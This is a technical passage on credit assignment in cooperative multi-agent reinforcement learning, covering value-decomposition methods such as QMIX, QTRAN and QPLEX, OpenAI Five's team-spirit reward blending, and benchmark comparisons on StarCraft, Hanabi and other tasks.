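Agents can act separately without their values having to add up. The requirement is only that when each agent picks its own best action, the result is also the best joint action according to the team's value function. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this the *individual-global-max* condition, or IGM:

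$$\arg\max_a Q_{tot}(h, a) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1),\; \dots,\; \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\Big)$$

It also reduces the computation needed for training. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but finding the best one takes only 50 comparisons of individual values.

QMIX, which appeared in 2018, satisfies the condition by letting the total be any function that never falls when one agent's value rises:

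$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

This is enough for IGM, because replacing the agents' actions one at a time with each agent's highest-valued action can never lower the total. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, enforce this condition with a *mixing network*, which takes the agents' values as inputs and has no negative weights. A second network sets those weights from the full state of the environment, which is available during training. The designer can discard the mixing network after training, because each agent acts on its own values alone.

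In VDN every agent's network receives the same error. QMIX scales the error for agent $i$ by the slope $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i$, which can be large in one state and zero in another, so the learned division can change within an episode.

Rashid and colleagues show the benefit in a two-step game. Agent 1 first picks one of two rooms. In room A the team earns 7 whatever the agents do. In room B it earns 8 if both agents choose the second action, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. After 5,000 episodes of random play, VDN estimated the best outcome in room B at 6.51, below the 7 available in room A, so agent 1 chose room A. QMIX learned the correct value of 8, so agent 1 chose room B. Agents trained with VDN would have chosen the right actions in room B, but VDN undervalued the room, and Q-learning carries such errors back to earlier decisions.

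QMIX still fails in the game of gathering and helping. With equal amounts of data on each joint action, the best monotonic fit is 8 when both agents gather, 8 for either good pair, where one gathers and the other helps, and 4 when both help. Its squared error is 6, compared with 16 for the additive fit, but it cannot distinguish the good pairs from both agents gathering. Because the fitted value rises from 4 to 8 when one agent switches from helping to gathering, each agent must value gathering above helping. Both therefore gather, and the team gets 6.

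Rashid and colleagues point out that QMIX can't exactly represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates are doing at the same moment. It may still find the best action. For example, if two agents earn 8 when both choose the second action, 2 when both choose the first and 1 when their choices differ, QMIX gets the lower values wrong but still picks the pair of actions worth 8.

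### Weighted QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX

Later methods try to keep the IGM condition while fitting more kinds of team value.

*Weighted QMIX* (2020) keeps the monotonic mixing but gives some joint actions more weight than others in the fit. To choose the weights, it also learns an unrestricted value function of the joint action. The paper proves that two particular weightings recover the correct best joint action for any team value.

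That guarantee is of little use in the game of gathering and helping. If the two good pairs get ten times the weight of the other outcomes, the monotonic fit gives roughly 8.9 to each good pair and to both agents gathering, and 4 to both helping. This is almost the right value for the good pairs, but the agents still both gather. Data from agents that have already settled on different roles work better. If one gathers, the other helps and each acts at random 10% of the time, the best monotonic fit keeps them in those roles, because the opposite pairing, which it cannot also rate highly, makes up only a quarter of a percent of the data.

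QTRAN, by Son and colleagues, drops monotonic mixing. It trains an unrestricted network to estimate the team's true value, alongside a sum of individual values plus an offset that does not depend on the actions. This total must equal the true value at the joint action the agents prefer, and be at least as high as the true value for every other joint action. The total can therefore be quite wrong about poor joint actions while the agents still choose the best one.

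Son and colleagues report that QTRAN found the best joint action in a small matrix game, while VDN and QMIX did not. In other tasks, its lead grew as the penalties for failing to cooperate became harsher. But solving QTRAN's conditions exactly takes too much computation, so the method penalises violations of them and reduces those penalties by gradient descent. Rashid and colleagues found this hard to optimise. On one easy StarCraft map, QTRAN took far longer than VDN and QMIX to reach the same performance, and on another it never performed well. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that newer methods often outperform QTRAN.

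QPLEX builds the condition into the network instead. It rewrites each agent's value as a state value plus an advantage $A_i$, which is 0 for the agent's best action and negative for the others. *QPLEX* (2020) proves that requiring the best actions to agree in terms of advantages is equivalent to IGM. The total, in the form given by *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is

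$$Q_{tot}(h, a) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + \sum_i \big(\lambda_i(h, a) - 1\big) A_i(h_i, a_i)$$

which simplifies to the sum of the state values plus $\sum_i \lambda_i A_i$. The weights $\lambda_i$ must be positive, but they can depend on what all the agents do.

That freedom is enough for the running example. Suppose the state values sum to 9, agent 1 prefers gathering, agent 2 prefers helping, and each agent's other action has an advantage of −1.

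| Joint action | Weights that matter | Total | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 gathers, agent 2 helps | none | 9 | 9 |
| Both gather | $\lambda_2 = 3$ | 6 | 6 |
| Both help | $\lambda_1 = 5$ | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 1 helps, agent 2 gathers | $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.01$ | 8.98 | 9 |

The last total can come as close to 9 as the designer likes, so QPLEX can represent one gatherer and one helper as the best choice, though it still has to learn this solution during training.

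### Counterfactual credit inside a sum

VDN contains no explicit comparison with what an agent might have done. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, show that such a comparison can nevertheless emerge from fitting a sum. When every agent sees the full state, one exact round of fitting sets agent $i$'s value to

$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid s, a_i\,] - \frac{n-1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid s\,] + w_i(s)$$

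where $y$ is the Q-learning target and the averages run over the training data. The terms $w_i(s)$ are arbitrary amounts that sum to zero across the agents, like the 100 moved from one agent to another above.

In the running example with uniform data, the target averages 7.5 when agent 1 gathers, 6.5 when it helps and 7 overall. With two agents, subtracting half of 7 from each of the first two averages leaves the values of 4 and 3. The subtracted average acts as a counterfactual baseline, and the factor $(n-1)/n$ makes the agents' values add up to the team's value. If every joint action earned 10, two agents would get 5 each, whereas COMA would give both an advantage of zero.

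Wang and colleagues call this a powerful form of counterfactual credit assignment, but it is coarser than COMA's. Under COMA, agent 1's advantage for gathering is −1.5 when its teammate gathers and +2.5 when its teammate helps. The additive fit misleads the agents because it averages over the teammate's actions, which makes gathering look better by 1 in both cases.

The formula assumes that the agents chose their actions independently while collecting the data, with some chance of every joint action, and that each agent's observation reveals the full state. Wang and colleagues argue that a general formula without either assumption is unlikely to exist. Both assumptions often fail in practice. The maze players saw only a few squares. A store of past episodes mixes data from many stages of training, so the agents' actions can be correlated in the combined data even if they were independent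 in every episode.

#### When the values run away

An additive fit can also overestimate the value of a joint action, and Q-learning can compound the error because it computes its next targets from the highest estimate. Suppose two agents have two actions each. Three of the four joint actions earn a small reward and leave the state unchanged, while the fourth earns nothing and ends the episode. If the first three are worth $y$, the best additive fit to uniform data has a highest estimate of $\tfrac{5}{4}y$. The next targets include this estimate multiplied by $\gamma$, so the estimates grow without limit when $\tfrac{5}{4}\gamma > 1$, or $\gamma > 0.8$.

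Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of divergence can occur. In their two-state example, the estimates diverge to infinity from any starting point when $\gamma$ is between 0.8 and 1 and the data are uniform. A neural-network version of VDN diverged in the same task.

Learning from data on the agents' current behaviour helps. Wang and colleagues prove that if random exploration is low enough, at least one stable set of values leads to the best policy. In their example, the estimates stayed stable when the agents acted at random 10% or 1% of the time. The guarantee is only local, so the agents may need to start near the solution, as the gatherer and helper did.

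Methods that can represent every function satisfying IGM have a stronger guarantee. They converge to the optimal values from any starting point, provided the data cover all joint actions and each agent's observation reveals the state. The proof assumes that each round finds the best possible fit, which gradient descent on a neural network may not do. The proof also applies to the full family of functions, whereas QTRAN in practice only approximates the IGM condition.

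Wang and colleagues then trained agents on nine StarCraft maps using only fixed sets of recorded games. They added the full state to each unit's observation to match the theory. QPLEX and QTRAN did best and VDN did poorly, although a VDN learner had produced the recordings. QTRAN had done poorly when it had to collect its own data. Being able to represent the correct values may help more when the data are fixed than when the agents are still exploring.

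### Local rewards learned from a final outcome

Sometimes a team learns only at the end whether it won. Bui, Mai and Nguyen, in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use value decomposition to turn that outcome into a reward for every agent at every step. Their method, IMAP, gives each agent a learned action-value $q_i$ and state value $v_i$ and defines its local reward as

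$$r_i = q_i(h_i, a_i) - \gamma\, v_i(h_i')$$

Here $h_i'$ is the agent's history one step later. The team's reward at each step is a weighted average of the local rewards, with one fixed weight per agent. Training compares pairs of finished episodes and adjusts the values so that the episode with the better outcome gets the higher discounted total. Each agent then learns from its own local reward through PPO, while a shared critic learns from the team's reward.

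Despite the name "local reward", the environment does not record what each agent earned. The comparisons constrain only the team's total, and only enough to rank episodes, so many ways of dividing that total among the agents fit equally well. For example, suppose two agents have equal weights, and we add 1 to $q_1$ and subtract 1 from $q_2$ whenever the team reaches a certain state. Every episode keeps its score, but agent 1 now has more incentive to help the team reach that state and agent 2 has less.

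Bui and colleagues work out how far such shifts can mislead the agents. An agent's action can change its teammates' later rewards, which its own local reward leaves out. The omission does no harm if the gap between $v_i$ and the average of $q_i$ under the current policy is the same in every state. Otherwise the error in the agents' combined gradient, in a suitable measure of size, is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^t$$

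where $H$ is the length of the episode and $\epsilon$ is the most that any agent's gap varies between states. The bound has no separate factor for the number of agents.

It compares the local updates with the team score that IMAP has learned, which may be a poor guide to winning. It also applies to full returns, but the experiments shortened them slightly by using a setting of 0.95 instead of 1, which adds a second source of error. The researchers checked both in a small relay task by changing the local values while holding the team's reward, the policies and the critic fixed. The direction of the agents' updates changed as predicted.

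The main experiments covered nine StarCraft battles with only a win or loss at the end, and four simulated robots that received their total score at the end. The table gives averages over five runs for some of these tasks. Shared credit means every agent learns from the same team advantage.

| Task | Team reward learned directly, shared credit | IMAP's values, shared credit | IMAP's values, local credit |
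|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 10 against 10 (wins) | 21.4% | 31.7% | 33.6% |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 (wins) | 25.8% | 38.5% | 42.1% |
| Hopper (score) | 296 | 296 | 361 |
| HalfCheetah (score) | 2,479 | 3,329 | 3,854 |

In the StarCraft battles, most of the improvement came from the way IMAP learned the team's reward. Local credit added 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points, which is about the size of the variation between runs or less, though it helped in all nine battles. It made a larger difference on the robots, most clearly on Hopper. Part of that difference may come from a change in how much the agents explore, because the local version multiplies each agent's learning signal by its weight in the team's reward but leaves the bonus for random exploration at full strength.

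## OpenAI Five's team spirit: blending own and team reward

IMAP has to learn its local rewards because its tasks provide only a final outcome. In Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, each player controls a character called a *hero*, and the game tracks every hero's gold, experience, health and deaths during the match. OpenAI could therefore calculate an individual reward for each hero and then decide how much of it to share with the hero's four teammates.

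*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, the system that beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. The network learned through PPO by playing against current and earlier versions of itself. A parameter called team spirit, written τ, set how much the heroes shared their rewards, and OpenAI raised it during training.

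### How OpenAI scored a hero

Each hero makes roughly 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes, so a reward for winning gives little guidance on any one decision. OpenAI therefore also rewarded events that human players generally consider good and penalised bad ones. Each reward or penalty is either *solo*, given only to the hero concerned, or *team*, given in full to all five heroes.

| Event | Reward | Type |
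|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Team |
| Dying | −1 | Solo |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | Solo |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | Solo |

Heroes become far more powerful during a game, so the late stages would have dominated training. To prevent this, OpenAI scaled down rewards by 40% for each ten minutes of play, except the reward for winning.

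OpenAI Five also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. The rewards of all ten heroes then add up to zero, so the two teams can't both profit from an arrangement such as leaving each other alone to collect gold. OpenAI (2018) gave this reason when it announced the system. The subtraction also rewards defence, because every hero on a team loses 2.25 reward when the enemy destroys one of the team's first-tier towers.

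### The blend as a row of weights

Write $\rho_i$ for hero $i$'s own reward, including its team items, and $\bar\rho$ for the average over its team. The blended reward is

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average. The average contains a fifth of each hero's reward, so a hero's weight on its own reward is $1 - 0.8\tau$ and its weight on each teammate's is $0.2\tau$. Its weight on each enemy's reward is −0.2 at every τ, because the same amount is subtracted from all five heroes' rewards and averaging doesn't change that amount.

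| τ | Own reward | Each teammate's | Each enemy's | Gain to one teammate that offsets a loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | no gain is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.2 | 12.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.2 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |

The agent boundary thus includes all ten heroes, five of them with the negative weights that Baker's experiments left out. The last column divides the second by the third. In the game of gathering and helping, an agent that helps a gatherer gives up 2 and its teammate gains 5. If a hero helped on the same terms, its blended reward would fall by 1.22 at τ = 0.3 but rise by 0.08 at τ = 0.8.

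Adding up the five blended rewards gives

$$\sum_i r_i = (1-\tau)\sum_i \rho_i + 5\tau\bar\rho = \sum_i \rho_i$$

because five times the average is the total. Team spirit therefore moves reward between heroes without changing how much the team gets. If one hero earns 10 and the others nothing, at τ = 0.8 that hero keeps 3.6 and each of the others gets 1.6.

Raising τ weakens a hero's incentive to steal kills from teammates. Suppose a kill is worth 1 to whichever hero lands the final blow. A hero that takes the kill from a teammate gains the weight on its own reward and loses the weight on the teammate's, a net gain of $1 - \tau$. That gain is 0.7 at τ = 0.3 and 0.2 at τ = 0.8. At τ = 1 it is zero, and which hero gets the kill matters only through what that hero can do with the gold afterwards.

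#### Team items and solo items

Raising τ also makes team items more important relative to solo ones. A first-tier tower adds 2.25 to every hero's own reward, so it also adds 2.25 to the average, and each hero receives 2.25 at any τ. A solo item worth 2.25 adds only 0.45 to the average, which is all the hero that earned it receives at τ = 1, a fifth of what it gets for the tower.

At τ = 0, a hero gets a reward of 2.25 for collecting 375 gold, the same as for destroying the tower. At τ = 1, it would have to collect 1,875 gold to get as much reward as the tower gives. The team's total reward always counts the tower five times, once for each hero, so the heroes weigh gold against towers as the total does only at τ = 1.

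This also means that heroes still share some rewards at τ = 0, because wins and buildings count in full for all five, although Berner and colleagues describe this setting as every hero for itself. For example, a hero that dies while bringing down a first-tier tower still gets a net reward of 1.25, leaving aside any health and gold it loses or gains on the way.

### Why training started with a low team spirit

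Berner and colleagues say they ultimately care about τ = 1, because they want each hero to act for the whole team's success. They started with a lower τ to reduce the variance of the gradient, so that each hero gets clearer feedback while it learns to move, fight and use its abilities.

The earlier example of independent agents, each choosing between a useful and a useless action, shows roughly how large this effect is. With four teammates and five enemies, weighted as in the table above, an agent needs 20 episodes to cut the noise to a tenth of the signal at τ = 0, 37 at τ = 0.3, 233 at τ = 0.8 and 900 at τ = 1. The numbers for OpenAI Five would differ because its heroes share a network and their actions affect one another.

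COMA reduces noise by subtracting a baseline, which does not change the objective, whereas OpenAI Five reduced noise by changing the objective and then gradually changing it back. In the example this does no harm, because an action that is useful to the agent is equally useful to the team. When a hero's interest conflicts with the team's, as in kill stealing, a low τ trains the hero to act against the team's interest. The approach therefore relies on the two interests agreeing in most of what a hero learns early, and on later training to correct the rest.

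### The published schedules

OpenAI published four different accounts of how team spirit rose during training.

| Account | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, June 2018 | 0 | 1 |
| Notes on the reward, 2018 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 to April 2019 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Rerun, 2019 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The sources could all be right despite these differences. The announcement described the system on 6 June 2018, and Berner and colleagues date the start of their ten-month run to 30 June. In a report on a public match that August, OpenAI (2018) wrote that it usually trained each major version from scratch, but that the August version contained parameters that had been in training since 9 June. That date differs from the paper's, but both are later than the date of the system in the announcement. The 2018 notes give the values for the experiment then under way. "From 0 to 1" may be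 a rounded description of the same schedule.

In May 2019, OpenAI began a second training run, called Rerun, to find out how well the final design would do if trained from scratch. OpenAI kept team spirit at 0.3 for the first 13 days, then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. Within two months, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, and OpenAI stopped the run before a planned increase in team spirit to 1.0.

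Rerun therefore overtook OpenAI Five without the final stage at τ = 1 that OpenAI Five had. This doesn't show that 0.8 is the better setting, because Rerun trained from the start with the final network, game version and list of observations, while OpenAI Five had to adapt to more than twenty major changes during training. Rerun's other settings had also not reached their planned final values.

### Testing team spirit in early training

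Berner and colleagues also compared several values of team spirit. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system based on wins and losses against opponents of known strength. On their scale, random play scores 0, a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scores 254. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games.

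Below a TrueSkill rating of 125, the run with τ = 0 learned fastest. Runs with τ = 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the run with τ = 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest. TrueSkill depends only on which team wins, so training heroes mainly on their own results improved the team fastest at first.

The comparison covers only early training. A rating of 175 is 79 points below that of the version that beat the champions. Berner and colleagues hypothesised that τ = 1 would be best later on, because it optimises what they actually want. They could not repeat every experiment, but they estimated from four runs with identical settings that chance alone shifts a rating by about 2 points.

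The result fits the designers' account of noise, but it doesn't show that noise was the cause. Raising τ also shrinks a hero's reward for its own gold and health relative to team items such as towers. Agents early in training can earn gold long before they can destroy a base, so a low τ might have helped by putting more weight on skills they could already learn. Separating the two explanations would require raising τ while scaling up the solo items, so that a hero's reward for its own gold stayed the same.

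### A random team spirit in every game

At one point, OpenAI picked team spirit at random from four fixed values at the start of each game and let the network observe that value. The researchers hoped this would produce a variety of styles, some very selfless and some very selfish. After a short time they decided it wasn't helping and turned it off.

If it had worked, the researchers could have run a single network in the same situation at several values of τ and compared its behaviour, without differences in skill or length of training affecting the results. No other experiment on OpenAI Five allowed that comparison.

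The trial left 128 numbers in the network that had encoded the value of team spirit and no longer served a purpose. A team member later discovered by accident that setting them all to zero made the system win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. The researchers could not explain why zero was special. The change raised the win rate but left the reward about the same, which they thought might explain why training had never found it.

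Setting τ = 1 makes each hero's objective the team's average score on OpenAI's list of events. This removes the conflict between a hero and its team, but the score can stay level while the chance of winning changes, so a gap remains between the team reward and what the designer wants.

### The Divine Rapier

The Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, and either team can pick it up. In the original run, OpenAI introduced it on 28 November 2018 and saw no ill effects. In Rerun, which had every item from the start, both the reward and the TrueSkill rating began to fall once heroes started using the Rapier. After OpenAI banned the item, the rating rose again.

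Berner and colleagues suspect that team spirit explains the difference between the two runs. In the original run it had reached 1 before the Rapier was introduced, whereas in Rerun it never exceeded 0.8. A Rapier that changes hands may make a hero's future reward vary more, which makes that reward harder for the critic to predict.

At τ = 1, a hero's reward is the same whichever teammate picks up the Rapier and earns gold with it. At τ = 0.3, the gold counts at 0.76 in a hero's reward if that hero earns it, but at only 0.06 if a teammate does. Here a higher team spirit would reduce noise, the opposite of its usual effect. This applies only if the Rapier stays on the team. If an enemy picks it up, the loss is the same at every τ.

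The original system had also trained for five months before it encountered the Rapier, and may have been skilled enough by then to cope with it. Testing the conjecture would require a training run with the Rapier available from the start and team spirit set to 1.

### What observers saw

In June 2018, *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (Gershgorn, 2018) reported that the heroes stole kills from one another when OpenAI first rewarded each for its own results. As the researchers turned up team spirit, the heroes began to attack together. Brooke Chan, an engineer on the project, told Gershgorn that the heroes also put more effort into group fights and into saving one another.

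OpenAI's announcement adds that the system gave *support* heroes, who usually get resources last, a lot of gold and experience early in the game. It also repeatedly gave up its own safest part of the map to take over the enemy's. The commentator Blitz, who had played against the system, said it felt like "five selfless players".

People who played alongside the system had a similar impression. In MIT Technology Review's *A team of AI algorithms just crushed humans* (2018), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman says that a person who stood in for one of the five felt very well supported. He thought collaboration could emerge naturally from the incentives. In OpenAI's post on the 2019 matches, the commentator Sheever recalls that a computer-controlled teammate "gave his life for me". The researchers were surprised by how well the system played with people, because it had trained only with copies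 of itself.

### How much of this was due to team spirit

The formula predicts the decline in kill stealing more directly than it predicts the other observations. The immediate gain from taking a teammate's kill is proportional to 1 − τ, so it should disappear as τ approaches 1. The timing in Gershgorn's account fits this prediction. But the heroes were also getting more practice over the same period, and OpenAI did not report an equally long run with team spirit held low. More skilled heroes might have stolen fewer kills anyway, for example because they had learned that a well-equipped teammate helps to win fights.

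The same problem applies to rescues. At τ = 1, a hero's own life and a teammate's count equally, so a hero that dies to save a teammate gains as much reward as it loses, and gains more if the survivor then achieves something else. At τ = 0.3, it would usually lose more than it gains. However, one player's memory of a rescue can't establish that the hero died to save the teammate rather than because an attack went wrong.

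Group fights are weaker evidence, because fighting together can benefit even a selfish hero. Before its 2018 announcement, OpenAI noticed that all five heroes tended to stay in one part of the map and fight whoever came. They gained quick rewards but missed resources elsewhere. In the ten-month run, Berner and colleagues saw large group fights early in training, probably while team spirit was still low. Later, the system also learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind.

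Berner and colleagues also trained a version with a reward based only on winning or losing. All five heroes receive the same reward in this case, so blending own and team reward doesn't change it. This version learned far more slowly but reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, and its heroes coordinated their fights near the end of games. Heroes can therefore learn this kind of coordination without solo rewards or a gradual rise in team spirit.

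The gold that went to support heroes is just as hard to interpret. In the ten-month run, the system came to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. Both patterns are compatible with a high team spirit. When a hero's reward doesn't depend on which teammate collects the gold, the system can direct gold wherever it helps the team most, which may be to a support hero in one version of the game and a strong attacker in another. The June games were also a special case because both teams had to use the same five heroes, as The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports.

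Some features of the play had other causes. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the system's constant attacking to a rule that gave every hero its own courier, a unit that delivers items. The couriers kept bringing healing supplies, so wounded heroes did not have to retreat. Hand-written rules also handled item purchases, including which heroes bought equipment for the whole team, so the heroes did not learn from the reward to spend their gold on the team. OpenAI credits the system's improvement between its defeats in August 2018 and its victory in April 2019 to eight times as much training computation.

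Information about teammates also helped the heroes cooperate. A reward for helping a teammate is useful only if a hero can tell when that teammate needs help, and these heroes nearly always could. Irpan (2018), who followed the project from outside, was at first struck that one number, team spirit, was enough to produce teamwork without any communication between the networks. He then noticed that each copy could see its teammates' positions, health and abilities at all times, which is usually enough to work out what they have just done. In the final version, the five copies also pooled part of their processed observations.

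The best evidence that team spirit itself made a difference is the early comparison of learning speeds, which measured only how often teams won. Evidence on behaviour has to come from other games, in which researchers varied only how much of the others' reward each agent was trained on.

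## Whether dividing credit beats a plain team reward

OpenAI's team spirit changed each hero's objective, whereas COMA and value decomposition keep the team reward as the objective and are meant to give each agent a clearer signal about its own contribution. These methods need extra components, and researchers disagree about whether they are worth adding.

One argument for dividing credit is that a shared reward is a noisy signal for each agent, because it mostly reflects what the other agents did, and more so as the team grows. Early experiments seemed to confirm that this noise matters. In the StarCraft battles of *QMIX* (2018), agents that each ran Q-learning on the whole team reward never learned to win consistently. VDN did better in every scenario, partly because its units learned to concentrate fire on one enemy at a time.

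The opposing view is that those agents failed because they used the wrong learning algorithm or settings, and that a better learner can learn from an undivided reward.

### StarCraft, 2019 to 2021

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles, known as SMAC, that became the field's usual test. As in COMA's original tests, each unit is an agent and all units receive the same reward. The paper compared four learners on 14 maps. Independent Q-learning (IQL), in which every agent learns from the plain team reward, won 31% of battles on average. Of the three methods that divide credit, QMIX won 65% and VDN 53%, but COMA won only 18%, about the same as a hand-written strategy.

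COMA's low score may have little to do with its baseline. Rashid and colleagues attribute the low score to COMA learning only from games that its current policies have just played, whereas Q-learning can reuse stored games. IQL and VDN both reuse stored games, so the comparison between them is fairer. VDN scored higher than IQL on nine maps, lower on one and about the same on four.

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) reported a strong result for the plain team reward in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* Their method, independent PPO (IPPO), gives every agent the team reward and a critic that uses only that agent's observations. The agents share network weights, but the method doesn't estimate how much each agent contributed. On three of the hardest maps, IPPO won 80%, 60% and 90% of battles, more than QMIX did.

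They attribute this mainly to PPO's clipping. Let $x$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and $A$ its advantage. PPO pushes up

$$\min\big(xA,\; \mathrm{clip}(x,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $x$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an update gains from raising a good action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but gains nothing by going further. Limiting each agent's updates may also keep its teammates' environment from changing too fast. Without any clipping, the method did badly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for it.

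Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, searched equally widely for good PPO and QMIX settings. They also tested multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), whose critic receives the full state but still estimates only the team's expected future reward. Across 23 maps with six runs each, median win rates averaged 97% for MAPPO, 95% for IPPO and 87% for QMIX. Two maps account for about half of QMIX's deficit.

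QMIX later caught up when Hu, Harding and colleagues tuned it separately for each map in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They changed settings such as the optimiser, the network size and the length of the exploration period. The table shows win rates on four hard maps.

| Map | QMIX in 2019 | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Hu and colleagues | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues |
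|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1% | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 3% | 9% | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 2% | 83% | 93% | 83% | 84% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 49% | 39% | 100% | 70% | 94% |

The columns differ in tuning effort and length of training, so we can't use them to rank the methods. They do show that tuning matters a great deal. On the second map, QMIX's scores ranged from 3% to 93%, a wider spread than the gap between QMIX and MAPPO in any one paper.

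Hu and colleagues also ran nine methods with the same set of tricks, five times each. Across nine harder maps and a predator-prey game, QMIX averaged 94.9% and VDN 91.2%, so VDN's simple sum did nearly as well as QMIX's mixing network. DOP, which combines COMA's kind of credit with a decomposed critic, averaged 44.1%. None of the nine was IQL, IPPO or MAPPO, so the results compare ways of dividing credit with each other, not with a plain team reward.

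The maps were also an easier test of coordination than they seemed. SMACv2, which introduced a successor benchmark, showed that agents could solve some of the original maps with little feedback from their observations. On such maps, agents can do well by largely following a memorised sequence of moves. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had earlier found that IPPO did well in StarCraft but failed in the same way as many value-decomposition methods in a stag hunt with a penalty for hunting alone. They suggest that units in a battle can coordinate step by step, so they rarely have to get a joint move right all at once.

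### Other games and larger teams

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine methods on 25 tasks with five runs each. They tuned every method on one task in each environment. Two pairs of methods are especially useful for this question because the methods in each pair differ almost only in how they assign credit.

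IQL and VDN are one such pair. On the 19 tasks other than the small matrix games, VDN had the higher average on ten, IQL on seven, and they tied on two. Many of the differences were small. The advantage of dividing credit was much weaker than in the 2019 StarCraft results.

The other pair is COMA and MAA2C, an actor-critic method that subtracts one state value from the team's return. COMA did worse on all 19 tasks, although it had beaten a similar learner in the original COMA paper's StarCraft tests. Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's counterfactual advantage had very high variance. COMA's baseline should reduce noise when the critic is exact, so the problem is probably errors in the critic, as in Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator.

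The benchmark also included Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, with 25 rounds per episode. IQL's average of 195 and its spread are consistent with two of five runs ending on the best outcome (11 a round), one on 7 and two on 5. The figures for COMA, VDN and QMIX are each consistent with only one run in five ending on the best outcome. Dividing credit evidently did not help agents switch to the best pair of actions.

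Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues made a more recent and broader comparison in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025). They ran 11 methods on tasks without opponents, five times each, for the same number of steps and mostly with default settings. The four most consistent were MAPPO and MAA2C, which use the plain team reward, and QPLEX and CDS, which use value decomposition. CDS builds on QPLEX and encourages agents to behave differently from one another. COMA had one of the lowest scores overall, though it remains a common baseline, including in *HLSMAC* (2025), a StarCraft benchmark for high-level strategy.

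The researchers varied the number of agents in several kinds of task, and the table below shows two of them. In the first, agents spread out to cover landmarks without colliding. In the second, they stand on pressure plates to unlock a series of rooms. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | COMA | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 4 agents | −1,190 | −971 | −1,177 | −1,278 | −767 |
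| Landmarks, 8 agents | −5,962 | −5,926 | −6,249 | −6,414 | −13,260 |
| Pressure plates, 4 agents | −282 | −136 | −4,392 | −211 | −652 |
| Pressure plates, 6 agents | −547 | −494 | −12,360 | −3,462 | −5,184 |

As the team grew, QPLEX went from first to last of these five methods on the landmark task, and QMIX fell far behind on the pressure plates. If noise from teammates were the main obstacle, methods that divide credit should have pulled ahead instead. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that value decomposition tends to settle on poor behaviour in larger teams. But adding agents also made the tasks harder in other ways, and QPLEX's score with eight agents varied widely between runs.

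Value decomposition did better on other tasks. In a cooperative version of Pong, where agents learn from screen images, QMIX and QPLEX scored about 200, while MAPPO scored 13 and MAA2C about zero. But the plain methods usually ran much faster. On a set of foraging tasks, the same number of steps took MAA2C about an hour on average, QMIX eight hours and QPLEX thirteen.

The effect of team size looks different in the card game Hanabi, where each player sees everyone's cards except their own and the team can score up to 25 points. Yu and colleagues compared average scores for teams of two to five players, taking the VDN scores from earlier work.

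| Players | IPPO | VDN | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.83 | 23.89 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.71 | 23.77 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.03 | 23.57 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 21.28 | 23.04 |

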